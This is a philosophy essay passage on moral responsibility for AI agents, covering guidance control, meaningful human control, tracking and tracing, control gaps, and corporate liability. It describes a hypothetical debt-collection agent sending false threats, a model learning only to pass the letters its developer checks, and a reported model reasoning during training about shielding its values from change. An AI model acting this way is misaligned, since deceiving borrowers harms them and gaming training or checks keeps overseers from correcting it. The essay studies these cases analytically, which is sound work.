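Suppose the debt agent sends Daniel the false threat about bailiffs, and when Daniel complains, it writes, "This was my decision, and I take full responsibility." Its developer trained it to reply to complaints this way. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the agent must believe this on the basis of evidence, not just say it.

We can test the agent's belief that it was the source of the act by showing it a threatening letter that a different system sent, or one that a clerk typed by hand, and complaining as we would about a letter of its own. If it says it is fully responsible for those letters too, its words don't depend on what it did. A sycophantic model that apologises for everything has therefore not taken responsibility even for its own acts. A child who is learning to take responsibility also learns to say "It wasn't me", which is good evidence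 that her apologies mean something.

It is harder to say what evidence could support a language model's belief that it is a *fair* target of blame. The girl with the ball had years of such evidence. People blamed her, sometimes unfairly, and she learned to tell the difference. She also blamed other people and saw that they had the same standing to blame her. A language model was trained on descriptions of all this, but few people have a settled practice of blaming language models, and a model's statements about its own standing may depend mostly on what its developer chose. The developer could have trained it to say "I am only a tool" instead. A belief that depends in this way on someone else's preference looks implanted, even if it is true.

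Children first learn that they are responsible from adults, before they have much evidence for it. That is not a problem, because they go on to test the idea in their dealings with others. An AI agent with a memory might do something similar if, over months of work, people objected to its decisions, it answered them, and it learned to tell justified complaints from unjustified ones. Its view of itself as responsible would then rest partly on its own record, even if that view first came from training. A model that begins every conversation afresh has no such record to learn from.

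This also makes the objection about people who never see themselves as fair targets of blame more serious for AI than for humans. The man with the temper can't arrange his own exemption, but a developer could exempt its model by training it to deny that it is responsible for anything. The developer would still have to answer for its own choices. But it is awkward for the theory if a company can decide whether its product is a fitting target of blame by choosing what the product believes.

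### Correction by training

When the employee objected to the letter about the bailiffs, she gave the debt agent a reason, which it could weigh and reject. Its developer could instead correct it by training, for instance by rewarding honest letters and penalising false threats. This would make the correction last, but the agent could learn different things from it. It might come to count deception against any message it writes. It might learn only to avoid threats about bailiffs, and go on deceiving borrowers in other ways. Or it might learn to recognise the sort of letter that the developer checks. All three results could earn the same score, because the developer directly rewards only the letters, not the reasons behind them.

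If training has changed the agent's values, we have to ask whether the new ones are its own, as we would with Sally. If training has changed only its letters, it still has its old values, and its good conduct is no more evidence of honesty than a thief's good behavior in front of a camera. Developers want to avoid the second outcome, but ordinary tests may not reveal it.

In 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models had reasoned, during training, about how its answers would affect its later values. A model that does this might give whatever answer it expects the training to reward, to keep the training from changing its values. A child does something similar by saying sorry just to end a conversation. Pettit's point about people who see through their conditioning might apply to a model that understands how its developers train it.

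One episode of such reasoning is weak evidence of ownership, even though the model seems to treat its values as its own to protect. The model was trained on many stories about characters who refuse to let others change them, and it may have been continuing one. Even if the reasoning did guide its answer, an agent can protect a value without having taken responsibility for it. On the afternoon she killed her neighbour, for example, Sally might have fought anyone who tried to restore her old values.

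Correction could come closer to upbringing if developers showed the model a proposed change and the reasons for it, asked for objections, and altered the plan when an objection was good. The change would then no longer bypass the model's capacity to assess it, and such bypassing is what Mele objects to in cases like Sally's. However, developers can't safely let a model veto its own correction, because the models that most need correcting may object most persuasively. Parents of young children make the final decisions for similar reasons, but they usually hand these over as the child's judgement improves. A developer who wanted a model's values to become its own would need some way to tell when the model's judgement had improved in this way.

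## AI systems that answer to human reasons

Hospitals and armies have to decide how to use AI systems before philosophers agree on whether those systems own their values. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapt Fischer and Ravizza's theory to help with that decision. They ask whether the people and the machine together respond to the relevant human reasons, rather than whether the machine is responsible for what it does.

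The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners wanted people to keep meaningful control, but they lacked a detailed account of what it was. Having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose treating the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. The requirements of responsiveness and ownership then apply to the whole mechanism, including the machine.

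### Tracking and tracing

Their version of responsiveness is *tracking*. An arrangement tracks human reasons if it would behave differently when those reasons, or the facts that bear on them, were different. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. One program seemed to have learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very well, but it was detecting the snow that appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

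Their version of ownership is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

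Suppose a hospital uses a program to decide the order in which emergency patients see a doctor. The program learned from old records which patients needed a bed. Ambulances mostly bring in serious cases, so it learned to move people up the list if they came by ambulance. Ruth drives herself in with chest pain, and the program puts her fourteenth. If she had come by ambulance with the same symptoms and test results, it would have put her second.

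The program fails to track how ill Ruth is, but it is only part of the arrangement. During the day, four nurses examine the patients and can change the order, and one of them moves Ruth up. At night, a single nurse has sixty patients and accepts whatever the screen shows. With the same program, the arrangement tracks Ruth's illness by day but not by night. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains why a person in the night nurse's position adds so little: operators have limited information and time, and they tend to accept what an automated system suggests.

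The arrangement also has to follow the doctors' judgement about what matters. If they decide during a measles outbreak that feverish children should leave the waiting room first, someone must be able to change the list.

Tracing fails here because no one has both halves of the knowledge it requires. The developer's engineer knows that the program relies on ambulances, but she assumes that nurses check every ranking. The hospital's medical director knows that families will hold him responsible for what happens in the queue, but he believes that the developer tested the program on people who arrive by car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same division of knowledge between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it.

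The engineer could fix this by telling the director about the flaw, if the director can do something about it, such as hiring another night nurse. The director also has a duty to ask. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a pilot should check in advance whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, and that designers should make such checks possible.

This approach avoids the difficulty raised by an AI model that outputs "I take full responsibility". The director bases his belief that he is a fair target of blame on the same kind of evidence as the girl who broke her brother's model ship.

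### Which reasons, and whose

Suppose the director secretly has the developer move privately insured patients up the list, and the program does this perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, in which a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war because she wants the military advantage. They say that the weapon tracks her reasons, though the reasons are bad, and that she is clearly culpable. So a system can be under meaningful human control and still be used to do wrong.

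Veluwenkamp (2022) objects to this way of understanding tracking. As we saw with the minister and the sugar tax, reasons that favour an act differ from reasons that move someone to act. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern the reasons that really favour or oppose the act, because even a hypnotised person has reasons that move them to act. If so, the program's obedience to the director doesn't show that the arrangement has the right kind of responsiveness.

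That seems correct, but it doesn't necessarily excuse the director. He is part of the arrangement, he knows that the sickest patients should go first, and he would presumably drop the scheme if an inspector were coming. So the arrangement recognises the reason against the scheme through him and goes ahead anyway, like the thief who knows she shouldn't steal.

A system that responded to every good reason could also be intolerably intrusive. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) imagines a gambling addict who tells his automated car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has excellent reasons not to go, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. Kozlovski discusses a proposal to limit in advance which reasons a system should consider. Under this proposal, the car would take account of pedestrians and traffic laws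 but not of whether its passenger's plans are wise.

Veluwenkamp also asks whose reasons the system should track. On some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, any moral reason for one person is a reason for everyone. Ruth's chest pain is then as much a reason for the engineer as for the director, so the arrangement's response to it doesn't show which of them is in control. Veluwenkamp therefore prefers to use tracking only to check that the arrangement responds to the right reasons, and tracing to determine who is responsible.

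Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, answer that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. They describe a research leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence. It declines each meeting for a sensible reason, such as a clash in her diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it turns away mostly students, whom she has a special duty to supervise. That duty is hers and not the developer's, so the reason the agent has failed to track is clearly hers.

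Roles help in the hospital too, because the director's job is to make the queue safe at night. A role establishes who ought to have been in control, but we still need tracing to find out whether that person was.

The clauses of guidance control test one act at a time, and the research leader's case also shows a limit of this approach, because nobody could fault any single refusal. Baum and colleagues therefore want the user to write down her purposes, her limits and when the agent should consult her, and then to inspect the pattern of its decisions and revise her instructions.

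### From gaps in responsibility to gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think that the worry about responsibility gaps is confused. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, yet it is impossible to blame any human being for it. Their argument against such gaps is short:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
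2. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.

List says there is a shortfall when people bear less responsibility for what an AI system did than a human would have borne for doing the same thing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that an adult human is the wrong comparison. If the system is not a moral agent, they argue, we should compare it to a small child, and we don't think anything is missing when nobody blames a toddler. Their reply shows that something is wrong with List's definition, but it doesn't remove the worry.

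They add that somebody is often indirectly to blame, as the director would be for leaving one nurse with sixty patients. The 2025 chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly holds that several people were responsible for the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, and that the difficulty was to work out who was responsible for what.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to talk about *control gaps*. An agent has a control gap if its control over events falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. Their notion of moral control is roughly Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. The word "emulate" covers machines that are not moral agents but can still behave more or less as if they responded to moral reasons. They count control as insufficient when the agent exposes other people to a morally unacceptable risk.

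The hospital therefore has a control gap every night, including nights when nobody comes to harm, whereas the question of blame for an injury arises only after someone has been hurt. The people who design the system, set it up or regulate it have a duty to close the gap. Until they do, it will often excuse those who work with the system, like the night nurse. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest four ways to close a control gap, which we can apply to the hospital:

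| Remedy | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|
| Make the system a moral agent | Use a program that recognises patients' needs as reasons and acts on them |
| Give people meaningful control | Hire more night nurses, tell them about the ambulances and give them time to look at patients |
| Build in safety measures | Add a rule that anyone with chest pain sees a nurse within ten minutes |
| Restrict where the system works | Use the program only by day, or only for minor injuries |

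Only the first remedy depends on whether an AI system can be a moral agent. It may not be the safest remedy, because a machine with full moral agency might also have a bad will, a question Veluwenkamp and Hindriks raise in a footnote.

If Ruth dies in the queue, her family will probably want an explanation as well as a safer queue. Baum and colleagues hold that a person who delegates work to an AI agent must be ready to explain and justify the instructions they gave it, even if they were not at fault, because they had an opportunity to take precautions. The family can therefore question whoever delegated the work without first deciding that this person deserves blame.

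### When a corporation acts through an AI agent

The law has a related difficulty with companies, which the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis explains in a summary of his work for Oxford Law Blogs (2019). Courts usually decide what a company knew or intended by asking what its employees knew or intended. If a bank's trading program trades on inside information and no employee intended this, the bank may escape liability. Diamantis proposes that the law treat the program's conduct as if employees had done it, and ascribe to the bank whatever knowledge or purpose it would then have had.

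In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis draws on the philosophical thesis that a mind includes anything that contributes enough to its thinking, such as a calculator. A company's mind would then include the algorithms it thinks with. In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) decides which algorithms count as a company's own by asking whether the company substantially controls them and substantially benefits from them.

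This fits the idea that a company's decisions can emerge from departments that never meet, since a program can take over the work of a department. In the earlier example, the property company's software never passes tenants' letters to the model that sends eviction notices. When clerks did this work, one of them would have read that the bank had lost the tenant's payment. Now nobody does, and no other step in the eviction procedure would bring it to light, so the company can't respond to the lost payment any more than the model can.

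Under Todd and Tognazzini's clause, this blindness seems to excuse the company for the eviction. But when the company decided to replace its clerks, it still employed people who knew what tenants write about, so we can blame it for that decision, just as we can blame the company that stopped sending safety reports to its committee. Diamantis's proposal would reach a similar result more directly, by treating the company as if its clerks had ignored the letters. This is a sensible rule for a court, since firms would otherwise have a reason to automate to avoid liability. But it attributes to the company knowledge that no person or system in the company had, so it is better as a rule about liability than as an account of blame.

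If the software does pass on the letters, the company may know more than its staff do. Suppose the agent notes in its log that the tenant has paid but sends the notice anyway because of its instructions, and no employee reads the log. We compared a file nobody has read to an unopened letter, but here the company's own procedure has opened the letter and used what it says, so the company can't easily plead ignorance. Neither the agent nor the purchasing department needs to be a moral agent for this to be true.

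When a company rents its model from a developer, it is harder to say whether the mechanism is the company's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. Similarly, a company that knowingly lets a model decide its evictions has made those decisions its own. But if the developer changes the model without telling anyone, the company is more like a driver whose brakes have been tampered with, and its responsibility depends on whether it should have checked the model.

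### Where the approach may be too weak

Kozlovski accepts the general approach but argues that it neglects cases in which the reasons don't settle what to do. Suppose an AI system recommends which of two patients should get a kidney. One is younger, the other has been ill for longer, and neither has the better claim overall. Tracking requires the recommendation to change if the reasons change, but it doesn't determine which patient the system should choose.

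One proposal is to rank the reasons in advance. Kozlovski describes an automated car that lets its owner, Lucy, take the wheel because she wants to, and takes it back when she fails to slow down for an obstacle, because safety ranks higher than her wish to drive. Ranking works well in Lucy's case, but in the kidney case the designers would have to invent a ranking, because the reasons don't determine one.

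The problem is worse for a system than for a doctor who faces such a choice once. If the system always chooses the younger patient, it will in effect apply an age policy to thousands of people, perhaps without anyone having decided on it. The hospital can avoid this by choosing and publishing a policy itself. The choice would then trace back to people who can defend it, even though another hospital could reasonably have chosen differently.

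Tracing has its own weakness, because it doesn't settle how much a person has to understand. In a case that Kozlovski discusses, a manager, Herbert, rejects an applicant, April, on the advice of an accredited hiring program. The program is biased against Black women, but it doesn't explain its advice and Herbert has no grounds for suspicion. If it is enough to know how such programs usually behave, Herbert meets the condition, and April has to complain to someone who can't tell her why he rejected her. If he must know how the program reaches each recommendation, hardly anyone who uses a language model will meet it. A reasonable standard lies between these, and might require someone at the company to know how to look for the bias, for instance by submitting the same application under different names.

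Some critics of autonomous weapons will find even a strict version of the two conditions too weak, because they think it is wrong in itself to let a machine, however advanced, decide whether a person lives or dies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't think current weapons could attack on their own initiative in a messy environment and remain under meaningful human control, but they leave open that future ones could. They can reply to the critics that the commander who sends out such a weapon is still the one who decides. This reply becomes less convincing the longer the weapon operates by itself, because it will meet people and situations that the commander never considered.
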